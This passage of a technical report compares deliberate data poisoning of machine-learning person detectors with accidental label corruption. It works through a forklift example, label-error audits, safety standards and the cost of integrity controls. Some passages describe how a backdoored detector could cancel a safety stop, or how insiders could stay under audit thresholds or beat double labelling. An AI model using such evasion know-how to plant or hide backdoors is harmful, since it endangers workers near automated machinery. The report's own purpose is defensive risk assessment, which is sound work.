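The difference between 19% and 100% comes entirely from giving the same brakes a separate source of data. The effect should carry over to poisoning, since a brake with its own sensor works the same way whatever caused the error.

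Steering errors were much harder to correct, because braking doesn't put a car back in its lane. A forklift, by contrast, is safe when it stands still, so one independent stop function covers most of what can go wrong. This doesn't work for machines that can't simply stop, such as aircraft.

Adding safeguards sometimes meant that fewer accidents were prevented. When both distance and steering were wrong, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver and the other safeguards together prevented 52%, because the braking system overrode the driver's steering.

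The study was a simulation with a simple model of the driver. Even without an attack, the car crashed in 10 of 20 runs in one scenario, where the car in front braked to a halt. Chen and colleagues studied errors of a fixed size, whereas a backdoor might stop the car from detecting a person at all.

#### Checks that a plausible error passes

Plausibility checks reject outputs or commands that make no physical sense. The simulated car had limits on how hard it could accelerate or brake, and a forklift might reject a detection result if a person vanished from one image to the next.

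These checks work best against erratic faults, but a backdoor can produce a wrong answer that looks normal, like the smooth drop in the robot-arm experiment or the empty road in *BadDreamer*. If the forklift detector never registers the worker with the armband, no one disappears from one image to the next, and the truck breaks no rule by driving at normal speed down an aisle that appears empty.

The laser scanner avoids this problem because it doesn't use the detector's output. But it can't tell a person from a pallet, so the truck stops for both, and customers complain about the delays. The supplier might respond by letting the detector override the stop whenever it classifies the obstacle as something other than a person. A poisoned detector can then cancel the scanner's stop, and the truck again causes 25 injuries a year.

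## How does accidental data corruption compare?

Training data also gets corrupted by accident. Labellers make mistakes, sensors fall out of sync and scripts mix up formats, and a model trained on the resulting data can fail to detect a person, just as a poisoned one can. Researchers have measured several of these errors, so there is much better evidence on how often accidents corrupt data than on how often attackers do.

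### Labelling mistakes

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels disagreed with a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of the flagged examples in the largest collections. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the examples the algorithm had not flagged.

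At a label error rate of 3.3%, 6,600 of the forklift supplier's 200,000 training images would be mislabeled before any attack. If an attacker added 250 more, those would make up less than 4% of the mislabeled images.

Most of those collections have one label per example, but training a person detector requires a box around every person. The most common mistake is to leave a box out. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had crowd workers relabel four well-known image collections. Experts also searched 500 or 600 images from each collection for objects the original labellers had missed.

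| Collection | Visible objects without a label | Clear, larger objects missing, relative to the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 41.5% | 2.4% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 13.1% | 7.3% |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 11.1% | 3.6% |

The 41.5% figure for KITTI exaggerates the problem, because the dataset's makers deliberately left some regions unlabelled and marked them "don't care". Many of the other missing objects are small, partly hidden or in a crowd. The last column counts only objects at least 40 pixels tall that the new labellers clearly agreed on, so it is a fairer estimate of plain mistakes.

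KITTI's pedestrian labels are worse than this. In an earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, much the same team (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,497 images in which the original labellers had marked 896 pedestrians. Even under strict criteria, they found 206 pedestrians with no box or a badly placed one, which they report as an error rate of 18%. Under the loosest criteria, the rate was 49%.

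High error rates also occur outside driving. According to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), a study of automated factory inspection, human inspectors can miss up to 25% of certain types of defect. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) estimates that at least 27% of the 1,047 answers in a test of medical calculations are probably wrong. AI agents recalculated the answers, so some of the apparent errors may be the agents' own, but a separate audit found almost the same rate.

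### Rules that produce the same mistake every time

Some labels are wrong even though the annotators followed their instructions. Saeeda and colleagues interviewed automotive experts, who described guidelines that didn't define which pedestrians were "relevant", or whether someone on a scooter counted as one. One project used a US list of categories that had no entry for trams. Another expert described whole subsets of data, such as red cars, that were systematically mislabeled.

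Programs that assign labels automatically can make even more consistent errors. Large collections of chest X-rays usually get their labels from software that reads the radiologists' written reports. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) had radiologists examine 2,160 X-rays from one such collection. They found an enlarged heart in 1,080 of them, but the existing labels recorded it in only 14.

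In 1,011 of the 1,066 missed cases, the report simply hadn't mentioned the heart's size. The researchers suggest that doctors in acute care write about the problem they are treating and leave out long-standing conditions. The software had therefore read most of these reports correctly, and the mistake was to treat an unmentioned finding as absent. (Half the X-rays in this sample showed an enlarged heart, so the audit doesn't give an error rate for the whole collection.)

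*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives an example of the opposite mistake. The software labelled an X-ray as pneumonia although the report concluded that there was nothing "to suggest pneumonia". Two radiologists reviewed a sample of labels from two collections and disagreed with a substantial number of them.

Network traffic data has the same problem. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) cites research showing that tools that label traffic by application were wrong almost 100% of the time for some applications. A plant that used such a tool to label training data for an intrusion detector could get useless labels for one program even if the labels for most of its traffic were good.

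### Sensors, formats and storage

Sensor faults can also produce errors with a pattern. A rotating lidar takes about 0.1 seconds to scan its surroundings, and in that time a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres. The labels in a driving dataset are supposed to give every object's position at one instant. If a labeller draws the box around laser points recorded $\Delta t$ seconds earlier or later, an object moving at speed $v$ ends up in the wrong place by

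$$\text{error} = v \times \Delta t.$$

Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres in this way. The errors were mainly along the direction of travel, grew with speed, and affected nearby objects as badly as distant ones. They examined only ten sequences from each of three datasets, and for one dataset they chose the ten fastest, so 2.5 metres is an extreme. For a person walking at 1.5 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds gives an error of 15 centimetres.

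Calibration faults have a similar effect. One expert told Saeeda and colleagues that when sensors are out of sync, their data shows the same object in different places.

Format errors often arise when someone combines data from several sources. Paleyes and colleagues describe a project for the Atlanta Fire Department that joined 12 datasets, where the same building's address could be formatted or spelled differently. *Sanitizing Manufacturing Dataset Labels Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists terminology, labelling style and spelling among the causes of inconsistent labels. A mistake in converting formats or units usually affects everything from one source. If one labelling tool recorded boxes in pixels and the forklift supplier's script expected percentages, every box from that tool would be wrong.

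None of these audits measured how often storage or computing faults damage training data. The closest evidence is a remark by Saeeda and colleagues that unstable labelling tools had corrupted bounding-box coordinates. Storage and computing faults could follow either pattern. A failing disk might damage a few unrelated images, whereas an interrupted copy could lose all the labels from one warehouse.

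### Copies shared between training and test data

Duplicate images can make a model look better in testing than it is. If a test image also appears in the training set, the model may have memorised it.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) searched seven popular image collections for such overlaps. Identical images generally made up less than 3% of a test set, near-identical ones up to 7%, and the two together up to 10%. These figures are probably underestimates, because the search method was deliberately cautious. In a trial, it recognised only 16% of copies that had been altered, for instance by cropping, rotating or recolouring.

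A 10% overlap has a modest effect on its own. If a detector misses 5% of people in new images and none in the copies, the measured miss rate is 4.5%. The effect can be much larger when the whole test set resembles the training set. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two driving datasets whose training and test data often cover the same places. When researchers separated the data by location, the scores of models that draw road maps fell significantly.

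The forklift supplier could easily make this mistake, because it takes its training and test images from the same warehouse videos. If it splits the images at random, a test image may show the same worker in the same aisle as a training image recorded half a second earlier.

Engineers know about this problem but may not look for it systematically. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), ten engineers at a carmaker explained how they deal with it. They put more effort into prevention than detection, and usually noticed an overlap because a model's performance looked odd rather than through a dedicated tool, so they might miss an overlap too subtle to make performance look odd.

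### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Models tolerate scattered mistakes in their training data surprisingly well. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026) describes an industrial defect detector whose average precision, a score between 0 and 1, fell by only 0.006 when 5% of its training labels were randomly wrong. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* reports tests in which up to 16% of the training images of good parts were replaced with images of defective ones. The score of the detector that did best on clean data fell from 89.2 to 84.7, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, while one of the other five detectors improved.

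These results are reassuring only if real mistakes are also scattered, and many are not. Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the errors in their collections were systematic, with labellers confusing particular classes. Larger models also reproduced these errors more than smaller ones did, so a large model could score better than a small one on the original labels but worse on the corrected ones.

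The forklift example shows how much the pattern matters. Suppose 2,500 of the 200,000 training images show somebody sitting down, perhaps on a pallet during a break. The supplier has copied its labelling rules from a road project, where "pedestrian" meant someone standing or walking. Most of the contractors follow the rule, so 2,000 of the seated people get no box. KITTI has a separate category for seated people, so a project that used only its pedestrian boxes would have the same gap.

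Those 2,000 wrong labels are 1% of the training set. If they were spread evenly, they would affect 1% of each type of scene, including 25 of the images with seated people. Because they are all on images with seated people, they affect 80% of those images.

A simplified model shows what the detector learns from this. Suppose it can tell seated people from everything else, and assigns them all the same probability $p$ of being a person. If a share $w$ of them have no box, the average training loss on these images is

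$$-(1-w)\ln p - w\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p = 1-w$. The detector therefore learns to be as confident as its labels are consistent.

| Source of the wrong labels | Wrong labels among 2,500 images of seated people | Learned probability that a seated person is a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 scattered mistakes | 25 (1%) | 0.99 |
| One dishonest contractor | about 63 (2.5%) | 0.975 |
| The faulty rule | 2,000 (80%) | 0.20 |
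| An engineer who edits the label file | up to 2,500 (100%) | down to 0 |

If the truck stops whenever the probability is above 0.5, the faulty rule makes it keep driving towards seated people, while the dishonest contractor has almost no effect. Because the faulty rule applies to all 40 contractors, an honest mistake in the instructions can do more damage than deliberate sabotage by one contractor.

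A real detector might still recognise seated people because they resemble standing ones, which are labelled correctly. The supplier could also make the truck stop at any probability above 0.1, which would detect the seated people but cause more false alarms.

The faulty rule would probably go undetected in testing too if the contractors also label the test set. About 125 of the 10,000 test images show seated people, and about 100 of those would have no box, just as if an attacker had controlled the test labels.

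Tests against the new, fuller KITTI labels suggest that real detectors do learn to miss the kinds of objects their labellers left out. Penquitt and colleagues scored three detectors trained specifically for KITTI. These scored between 65 and 79 out of 100 against the original labels, but all three scored about 27 against the new ones. Three general-purpose detectors scored the same or better against the new labels, so the drop is unlikely to be due only to the extra objects being hard to see. Some of the omissions in KITTI were deliberate, but a detector cannot distinguish those from mistakes.

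Whether errors are random or systematic therefore matters more here than whether anyone intended them. A supplier that knows only its overall error rate can't tell which kind it has. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* compares label quality across 29 industrial scenes and concludes that the scenes don't differ systematically. But failing to find a difference in a statistical test doesn't prove that none exists, and errors could still be concentrated in one type of object within a scene.

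### Accidents that involved bad data

NASA's loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 is a famous accident caused by bad data. One program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds while another expected newton-seconds. The accident did not involve a learned model, and nobody was hurt.

The closest case involving both machine learning and a death is probably the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The board named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause, and the fault it found in the software was a design assumption rather than wrong labels. Still, the assumption resembles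 the forklift supplier's rule about seated people, because both leave out a category of people the vehicle will eventually encounter.

Neither accident shows that corrupted training data caused a learned model to injure someone, and none of the audits in this section links a wrong label to an injury. Accidental corruption of datasets is well documented, but its link to physical harm is documented nearly as poorly as poisoning's. The two respondents who told Grosse and colleagues about vehicles planning dangerous paths did not say whether the training data was the cause.

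### What an attacker can do that an accident cannot

An attacker can choose the target, whereas accidental errors tend to occur where labelling is difficult or a tool fails, and many of those errors are harmless. A rule that leads contractors to overlook parked bicycles slightly reduces the accuracy of the forklift supplier's model, but an attacker would try to make the model miss people.

Accidents can produce something like a backdoor. Rafferty and Rajan describe models that treat a pacemaker in an X-ray as a sign of chronic heart disease, because the two often appear together in the training data. If an interrupted copy left all the images from one warehouse without bounding boxes, the forklift detector might learn to ignore people wearing that warehouse's uniform. Nobody would know about this trigger, so people would set it off only by chance, whereas an attacker knows the trigger and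 can bring it to the truck deliberately.

Deliberate and accidental corruption differ less clearly in how hard they are to notice. An attacker can keep the number of wrong labels low, make them look like ordinary mistakes and perhaps edit the logs. A faulty labelling rule leaves a written record, but it can be just as hard to notice, because the labellers agree with each other and a reviewer who follows the same rule will approve their work.

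The clearest difference is that an attacker can adapt to checks. Suppose the forklift supplier rejects data from any warehouse with more than 5% wrong labels, and honest mistakes account for 3.3%. With 25,000 images per warehouse, an attacker who can edit the label file could make 425 more labels wrong in each, or 3,400 across all eight, without exceeding the limit. The attacker can deliberately stay within the limit, whereas a faulty rule that pushed the error rate above it would keep it there until somebody noticed.

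Tests of error-finding tools rarely include an attacker who is trying to avoid detection. *AutoVDC* (2025), for example, tests a cleaning tool on KITTI after changing about 30% of the annotations at random, spread evenly through the data. Even accidental errors are harder to find than these random changes. When Penquitt and colleagues tried three published methods on real errors, all three did worse than a simple list of the objects that a detector found but the labellers had not marked, with the most confident detections first. On KITTI, this list found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its entries were genuine errors. A tool that misses many accidental errors will presumably also miss errors designed to evade it.

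### The filter that looked like an attacker

Even after finding corrupted data, a company may not be able to tell whether someone corrupted it deliberately. One of the 139 practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues described "something kind of like a poisoning attack" on what was evidently a malware detector. One family of malware had become far too common in the training data, and the new model performed worse than the previous one, which affected the deployment. The practitioner blamed a "poorly configured filter" rather than an attacker.

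An attacker could have produced much the same training set by submitting thousands of samples from that family, so no one could have told from the data alone whether the cause was an accident or an attack. To rule out an attack, investigators would have to check the filter's settings, when they last changed and who submitted the samples. Finding a badly configured filter makes an accident much more likely but doesn't prove one, because someone with access to the settings could have changed them deliberately.

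An attack can also be mistaken for an accident. The resentful labellers in the same survey could have seemed merely careless if nobody had known about their grievance. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always tell whether reported incidents were attacks or ordinary failures.

Whether the corruption was accidental or deliberate, the company can repair the model by correcting the data and retraining it. But if the company treats sabotage as an accident, it will train the next model on data that the attacker can still reach.

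## How much effort on data integrity is justified?

A supplier has to decide how much to spend on keeping bad data out of its model, even if it can't tell sabotage from carelessness. This work is called integrity assurance, and it consists of the checks and records that show no alteration or damage has gone unnoticed. Many of the checks work whatever caused the corruption, so a supplier can start on them without knowing how likely an attack is, but it needs some idea of that likelihood to decide how much checking is enough.

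### What safety standards ask for

Functional-safety standards expect developers to deal with corrupted data whatever the cause, but they contain little about attackers.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has no rules for training data, but its rules on systematic faults still apply, because a model that learned from bad data has a fault built in during development. The edition also covers attackers, who were out of scope in the IEC's 2004 guide. Developers must consider malevolent and unauthorised action when they identify hazards. If such action is reasonably foreseeable, they should also carry out a security threat analysis.

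A supplier would struggle to argue that poisoning is unforeseeable, given more than 100 research papers on it and a warning from nine security agencies. But an attack can be foreseeable without being likely, and the analysis may well conclude that existing measures are enough.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report on AI and functional safety, covers machine learning directly. According to Nemko, a testing and certification company, it offers guidance but no mandatory requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists incorrect labels among the main causes of errors in learning and recommends a thoroughly defined process for preparing data. For every risk in the hazard analysis, developers should check that the test data include the relevant scenes in all their reasonable variations. If the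 forklift supplier had listed "person sitting in the aisle" as a risk and made this check, it would have had a good chance of finding the labelling rule that left out seated people.

The same text covers poisoning in two sentences, which define it and call the protection of training and data collection a known issue. According to a note, controlling malicious action is outside the document's scope. The text also suggests comparing the possible attackers with the possible victims, since protection against manipulated inputs may be unnecessary if they are the same people. In the forklift example they are different people, because a labelling contractor is a possible attacker but is in no danger from the truck.

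The planned successor, TS 22440, may go a little further. According to BSI, the British standards body, its scope includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety". This does not necessarily mean that a security analysis will be compulsory.

Carmakers have more detailed guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024). It covers a dataset from requirements to maintenance and includes a safety analysis of the data. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, developers carry out this analysis while setting the requirements, designing the dataset and building it. They also derive requirements from a list of properties that includes integrity, correctness, completeness and traceability. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) stresses that engineers must be able to trace each safety requirement to its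 dataset requirements and back.

A missing box around a pedestrian violates correctness whether the labeller left it out deliberately or by mistake. However, ISO's table of related publications includes no cybersecurity standard, and its safety analysis focuses on how an AI system can fall short without an attacker. Carmakers analyse attacks separately, under the vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. Unless the two teams talk to each other, the security engineers may protect the car's software but overlook the labelling contractors, and the safety engineers may look only for honest mistakes.

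SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, publishes guidance on data safety. The foreword lists bias, poisoning and omission together as problems that can affect machine-learning data.

### How aviation matches effort to consequences

Aviation already bases how carefully data is protected on the harm that corrupted data could cause. Aircraft navigate using databases of runways, beacons and routes, and DO-200B, published by the US standards body RTCA in 2015, sets out how companies should process this data. It has three assurance levels. Level 1 is for data whose corruption could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous failure, Level 2 is for data whose corruption could contribute to a major or minor failure, and Level 3 is for data with no effect on safety. Level 1 requires the most work to prevent and detect errors, and Level 3 requires the least.

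The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has assigned numbers to a similar scale. The acceptable chance of corruption was 1 in 100 million for the position of a runway threshold, 1 in 100,000 for a radio beacon at an airport, and 1 in 1,000 for a point on the boundary of a large block of airspace. These targets depend on what a wrong value could do to an aircraft, so deciding how much protection a runway's coordinates need doesn't require an estimate of how likely sabotage is.

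A supplier of person detectors could grade its data in a similar way, with two adjustments. First, it would grade whole parts of the data rather than single items, because one label among 200,000 has almost no effect, whereas a pilot may rely on a single runway coordinate. Images of people would get a higher grade than images of empty aisles. Second, the test set probably deserves the highest grade, because it is much smaller than the training set and the assessor relies on it directly.

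The other difference is that navigation data has an official original. A company can compare its copy of a runway coordinate with the value the national authority published. A training label is only someone's judgement of what is in the picture, with no official value to check it against, so even an exact copy of the label may be wrong.

### The argument that poisoning risk is close to zero

Raff and colleagues make the best-developed case against spending heavily on attacks. They define a company's exposure as

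$$\text{risk} = \text{probability of an attack} \times \text{cost of the attack}.$$

They apply this to poisoning, evasion, and the theft of models or data. For poisoning, they estimate a large cost but a probability of about zero, so the risk is also about zero. The result in their table is the same however much the attacker knows about the model. They acknowledge that the values depend on the scenario and "our judgment".

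Their main target is robust training, which makes a model harder to fool but usually less accurate, and which can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. To work out when it is worthwhile, write $A$ for the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ for the accuracy that robust training gives up, and $p$ for the share of predictions that are attacks. Assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and none succeeds against the robust one, which still makes ordinary errors. If every error costs the same, the two models break even when

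$$z = A\,p.$$

With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of predictions, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

This argument is particularly strong for a person detector, because an accidental miss can injure someone as badly as a deliberate one. Suppose people step in front of the supplier's trucks a million times a year, 100 of them wearing the trigger, and the detector normally recognises 99% of people. A robust version would recognise about 99 of the 100. It is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than about 99 misses across the whole million, an accuracy loss of 0.01 percentage points. And that is if somebody has definitely poisoned the detector. If the chance of that is 0.25%, the limit falls to about one extra miss every four years. (The numbers are invented.)

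The near-zero probability is a weaker part of the argument, because the risk depends heavily on how close to zero it is. If an attack costs €20 million, a probability of 0.001% gives a risk of €200, and a probability of 0.25% gives €50,000. The model also treats $p$ as a share of predictions, which suits evasion but not poisoning. A poisoner has to succeed only once, before release, and every truck then receives the fault.

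Raff and colleagues were also judging the average organisation, and a supplier of safety components may not be one. They make exceptions for attractive targets, governments and their suppliers, and successful companies whose models other companies build into products. They consider it realistic that a hacker could poison such a model to reach downstream customers. The forklift supplier sells a component for other companies' trucks, so it could fall under the last exception if it has enough customers.

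They recommend that these organisations review which models an attacker could exploit, make the riskiest ones more robust, and improve the process around them, for instance by having a person approve each retrained model. They also expect that as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option for attackers.

Raff and colleagues prefer to defend against poisoning by digitally signing each data-label pair. Signing does not reduce accuracy, so it is a much easier choice than robust training for a component that must not miss people.

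### When a control pays for itself

Suppose a data-integrity control costs the forklift supplier €50,000 per release of the detector. It saves €10,000 by catching accidental errors, and would stop 80% of attacks, each of which would cost €20 million. (These numbers are invented too.)

Write $C$ for the control's cost, $S$ for the accidental savings, $e$ for the share of attacks it stops and $L$ for the loss from one attack. The control breaks even at an attack probability per release of

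$$p^* = \frac{C-S}{e\,L} = \frac{€50{,}000-€10{,}000}{0.8\times €20{,}000{,}000} = 0.25\%.$$

The supplier should therefore buy the control if it expects an attack on more than 1 release in 400. This threshold varies widely when inputs are changed one at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability per release |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| The control catches no accidental errors | 0.31% |
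| It saves €45,000 in accidental errors | 0.03% |
| It stops only 20% of attacks | 1% |
| It costs €500,000 | 3.1% |
| An attack costs €200 million | 0.025% |
| An attack costs €1 million | 5% |

The savings from catching accidental errors are the easiest input to measure. The supplier can run the control on its existing data, count the errors it finds and estimate what they would have cost. If that cost is €50,000 or more, the control pays for itself even without an attack.

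The €10,000 may also be too low if it covers only minor corrections. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of containing an accidental fault, such as the rule about seated people, that is as costly as an attack, and the control would catch it 10% of the time. That adds €20,000 to the savings and halves the break-even probability to about 0.13%.

The last row could describe a truck with an independent stop. An attack would still lead to a recall and retraining, but it would hardly ever injure anyone, so preventing the attack is worth less. Money spent on either data integrity or the independent stop reduces the value of the other.

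A supplier that is unsure about the attack probability should use the average of its guesses, weighted by likelihood, rather than the most likely guess. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that it is an ordinary company facing an attack on 1 release in 10,000, and a 10% chance that it is a real target facing an attack on 1 in 50. The average is 0.21%, just below the break-even point, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. The supplier should therefore focus on working out whether anyone has a reason to target it, rather than on refining the 1-in-10,000 estimate.

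### Why safety engineers distrust these probabilities

Nobody has the data to check whether the attack probability is below 0.25%. By the same reasoning as for test images, it would take about 1,200 comparable releases without an attack to be 95% confident that it is. If victims noticed only half of the attacks, it would take about 2,400 releases without a noticed attack. Few suppliers of certified person detectors are likely to have made that many releases.

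The probability of an attack also depends on the supplier's own decisions. An attacker who learns that nobody checks the label file may decide to tamper with it, whereas a relay doesn't wear out faster because its owner stops inspecting it. If the supplier won a contract for cranes at a naval port, its history of supplying warehouses without incident would be a poor guide to the new risk.

For these reasons, IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate failure rates for random hardware faults, but for systematic faults it specifies development methods and checks that become stricter as the required integrity level rises. A safety engineer following this approach would choose data controls according to how badly a detector failure could hurt someone, much as DO-200B does.

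There is also a moral objection to the break-even calculation, because it treats an injured worker as a cost like any other. British safety law is stricter and requires an employer to reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than ten times the benefit, and the whole €20 million represented harm to people, the supplier could refuse the control only if it estimated the attack probability at below 0.025%.

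The effort that is justified also depends on what other companies do. According to ISO/IEC, whether a risk is tolerable depends on the context and on what current technology can achieve. If most suppliers start signing their training data, an assessor may expect every supplier to do so, regardless of an individual supplier's own calculation.

The calculation is still useful for comparing controls, because the unknown probability is the same for all of them. If a cheap control stops 60% of attacks and an expensive one stops 65%, the supplier can ask whether the extra five percentage points are worth the difference in price. The calculation can also show that a proposed control is worth its price only if attacks are implausibly common.

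### What each control catches

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), from the European standards body ETSI, covers ordinary cybersecurity practices before cryptography and the analysis of datasets and models. This order also makes sense for a supplier, because several of the most useful controls have nothing to do with machine learning.

In the table, an outsider is someone with no legitimate access to the data, and an insider is an employee or contractor who has it.

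| Control | Accident | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Prevent some, such as overwriting the wrong folder | Keep out anyone without a stolen login | Limit how much one person can alter |
| Change records | Help to trace and undo errors | Show the changes, if somebody looks | Identify the person, unless they can edit the log |
| Hashes and signatures | Reveal damage after signing | Reveal changes after signing | Reveal changes, except by someone with the key |
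| Double labelling | Catches individual slips, but not a faulty rule | Rarely helps if the label matches the doctored image | Catches one dishonest labeller, but not two working together |
| Audits against trusted samples | Catch common errors, and a faulty rule if the auditors don't follow it | Catch obvious changes, but few subtle ones | The same, unless the insider chose the sample |
| Independent test data | Reveal errors in the scenes that they cover | Reveal general damage, but not an unknown trigger | The same, if the insider can't reach the test data |

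#### Access limits and change records

Access limits take little effort and reduce the damage from accidents as well as attacks. At the forklift supplier, the script that joins labels to images needs only read access to the raw images. Distributing images to contractors at random also takes almost no effort. It prevents a dishonest contractor from receiving all the images from one warehouse, which would be the contractor's best chance of planting a backdoor.

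CISA and its partner agencies describe a fictional company that wants AI to predict when an industrial generator needs maintenance. The main risk they identify is replacing equipment too early, but the company must still protect the collected data and log any access or changes to it. The agencies evidently regard logging as a basic requirement, even where a mistake would mostly waste money.

Records are also useful after an incident, for instance to disprove an extortionist's false claim to have poisoned the detector.

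Someone who buys a dataset has no log to examine. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes that dataset documentation should list known successful attacks and malicious accesses, and explain whether the publisher will issue security updates. That would help honest publishers warn their customers, but only about attacks they have noticed.

#### Hashes and signatures

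A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel of an image changes its hash, so comparing hashes reveals any alteration. But an intruder who can replace an image may also be able to replace the stored hash. A digital signature prevents this by combining the hash with a secret key that the intruder doesn't have. An ordinary computer can hash and sign the forklift supplier's 200,000 images in minutes.

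A signature proves only that the data has not changed since somebody signed it. If a contractor marks a kneeling worker as absent and signs the label, the signature will still be valid. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still doctor an image before it reaches the labellers, get hired as a labeller, or do both. They argue that such an attacker can affect only new data, so the company can return to an earlier, trustworthy version of the data.

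That works if the supplier knows which version is trustworthy. It may not, if the attacker was there from the beginning.

The timing of signatures matters because they only reveal changes made after signing. A maintenance technician can't replace image files unnoticed if the trucks' cameras sign them during recording, but can if the supplier only signs the whole dataset just before training. Early signatures are less convenient, because cropping or resizing an image invalidates them. A program then has to check the old signature and create a new one at every processing step, and whoever controls that program can sign whatever they like.

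#### Double labelling

If a second contractor labels the images independently, disagreements between the two sets of labels expose most careless mistakes and any falsification by one person. At €0.25 per image (an invented price), labelling all 200,000 images a second time would cost €50,000.

Checking a random 10% of labels costs a tenth as much as checking every label. Suppose careful reviewers relabel 500 of each contractor's 5,000 images, and honest contractors get 5% wrong. An honest contractor will have about 25 errors in the sample. A dishonest one who also falsifies 1,000 labels will have about 120, which is hard to miss. One who falsifies only 100 will have about 35, a count that at least one of the 39 honest contractors will probably reach by chance. But 100 wrong labels, spread over images that honest colleagues also label, are very unlikely to change what the detector learns.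 The 10% sample therefore reveals falsification at roughly the scale where it starts to affect the detector.

Double labelling works less well against a group. If a state placed ten people among the 40 contractors, about 6% of the images would go to two of them, giving the group control of both labels on roughly 11,500 images. The group could avoid suspicion by labelling the rest honestly.

Double labelling also fails when both labellers share a weakness. Two contractors who follow the same faulty rule will agree on the wrong answer, and so will two copies of the same AI labelling agent.

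#### Trusted samples and independent tests

A trusted sample is a small set of expert-verified examples against which the supplier compares the rest of the data. Its usefulness depends on how trustworthy it is. Han and colleagues cite a study of five defences that rely on a clean sample. All five failed when less than 1% of the sample was poisoned, and for one of them a single poisoned image among 100 made the results worse than random guessing.

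Large samples are also expensive to inspect carefully. Han and colleagues mention one defence that assumes the developer has verified 20% of the training data, which would be 40,000 images for the forklift supplier. A human audit of a few hundred images would cost far less and find most common mistakes, but it would miss most of the images that an attacker has altered subtly.

Independent test data let the supplier check the finished detector without trusting the people who built the training set. A separate team should record and label the images, working from the safety requirements rather than the contractors' instructions. Otherwise the faulty rule about seated people would appear in both sets. The supplier could give the assessor a hash of the test set before training begins, so nobody can later adjust the test to fit the detector.

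None of these controls reliably catches an insider who tampers with both images and labels before anyone signs them and uses a trigger that nobody thinks to test. Against that attacker, the supplier depends mainly on limiting how many images one person can alter and on ensuring that the truck can stop without the detector.

### Matching effort to the pipeline

The right controls depend on whether the supplier keeps its data within one team, outsources the labelling or retrains on customers' data. The first row of the table repeats the head counts from the earlier example. The second row shows the chance of an attack per person that corresponds to the 0.25% break-even probability, assuming that the supplier makes one release a year and that all these people are equally likely to attack.

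| | Closed | Outsourced | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can alter 1,000 or more images and their labels | 10 | 13 | 613 |
| Break-even chance per person per year | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 245,000 |
| Where to add effort | Test data kept outside the team | Random allocation and sample relabelling | Independent labels and checks by site |

A closed team of ten can manage with access limits, change records and hashes, which it should want anyway to protect against accidents. The team's main weakness is that the same ten people can alter everything. Having someone outside the team keep the test data addresses this more directly than having the engineers check each other's labels.

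Outsourcing hardly changes the break-even chance, since contractors control only labels. It does increase the number of honest mistakes that pass between companies, which is the main reason to relabel a sample. The supplier should also insist on receiving the individual labels with the account that entered each one, because merged final answers would hide careless or dishonest contractors.

The retrained product justifies much more effort. Few suppliers could confidently rule out a chance as small as 1 in 245,000 that a particular warehouse worker spends a year giving false answers. Workers are far more likely, though, to press the wrong button because they are in a hurry than to lie deliberately. The supplier can deal with both problems by sending the images to its usual labellers and using the workers' answers only to find interesting scenes. It can also compare sites, since a warehouse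 where people almost never appear in stopped images deserves a closer look.

Checking every release is expensive if the supplier retrains often. If it retrained every month at the same cost and savings per release, the control would cost a net €480,000 a year, and attacks would have to occur at a rate of 3% a year to justify it. Checking only the new images each month would be cheaper, as long as signatures show that the old ones haven't changed.

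### The case against spending more

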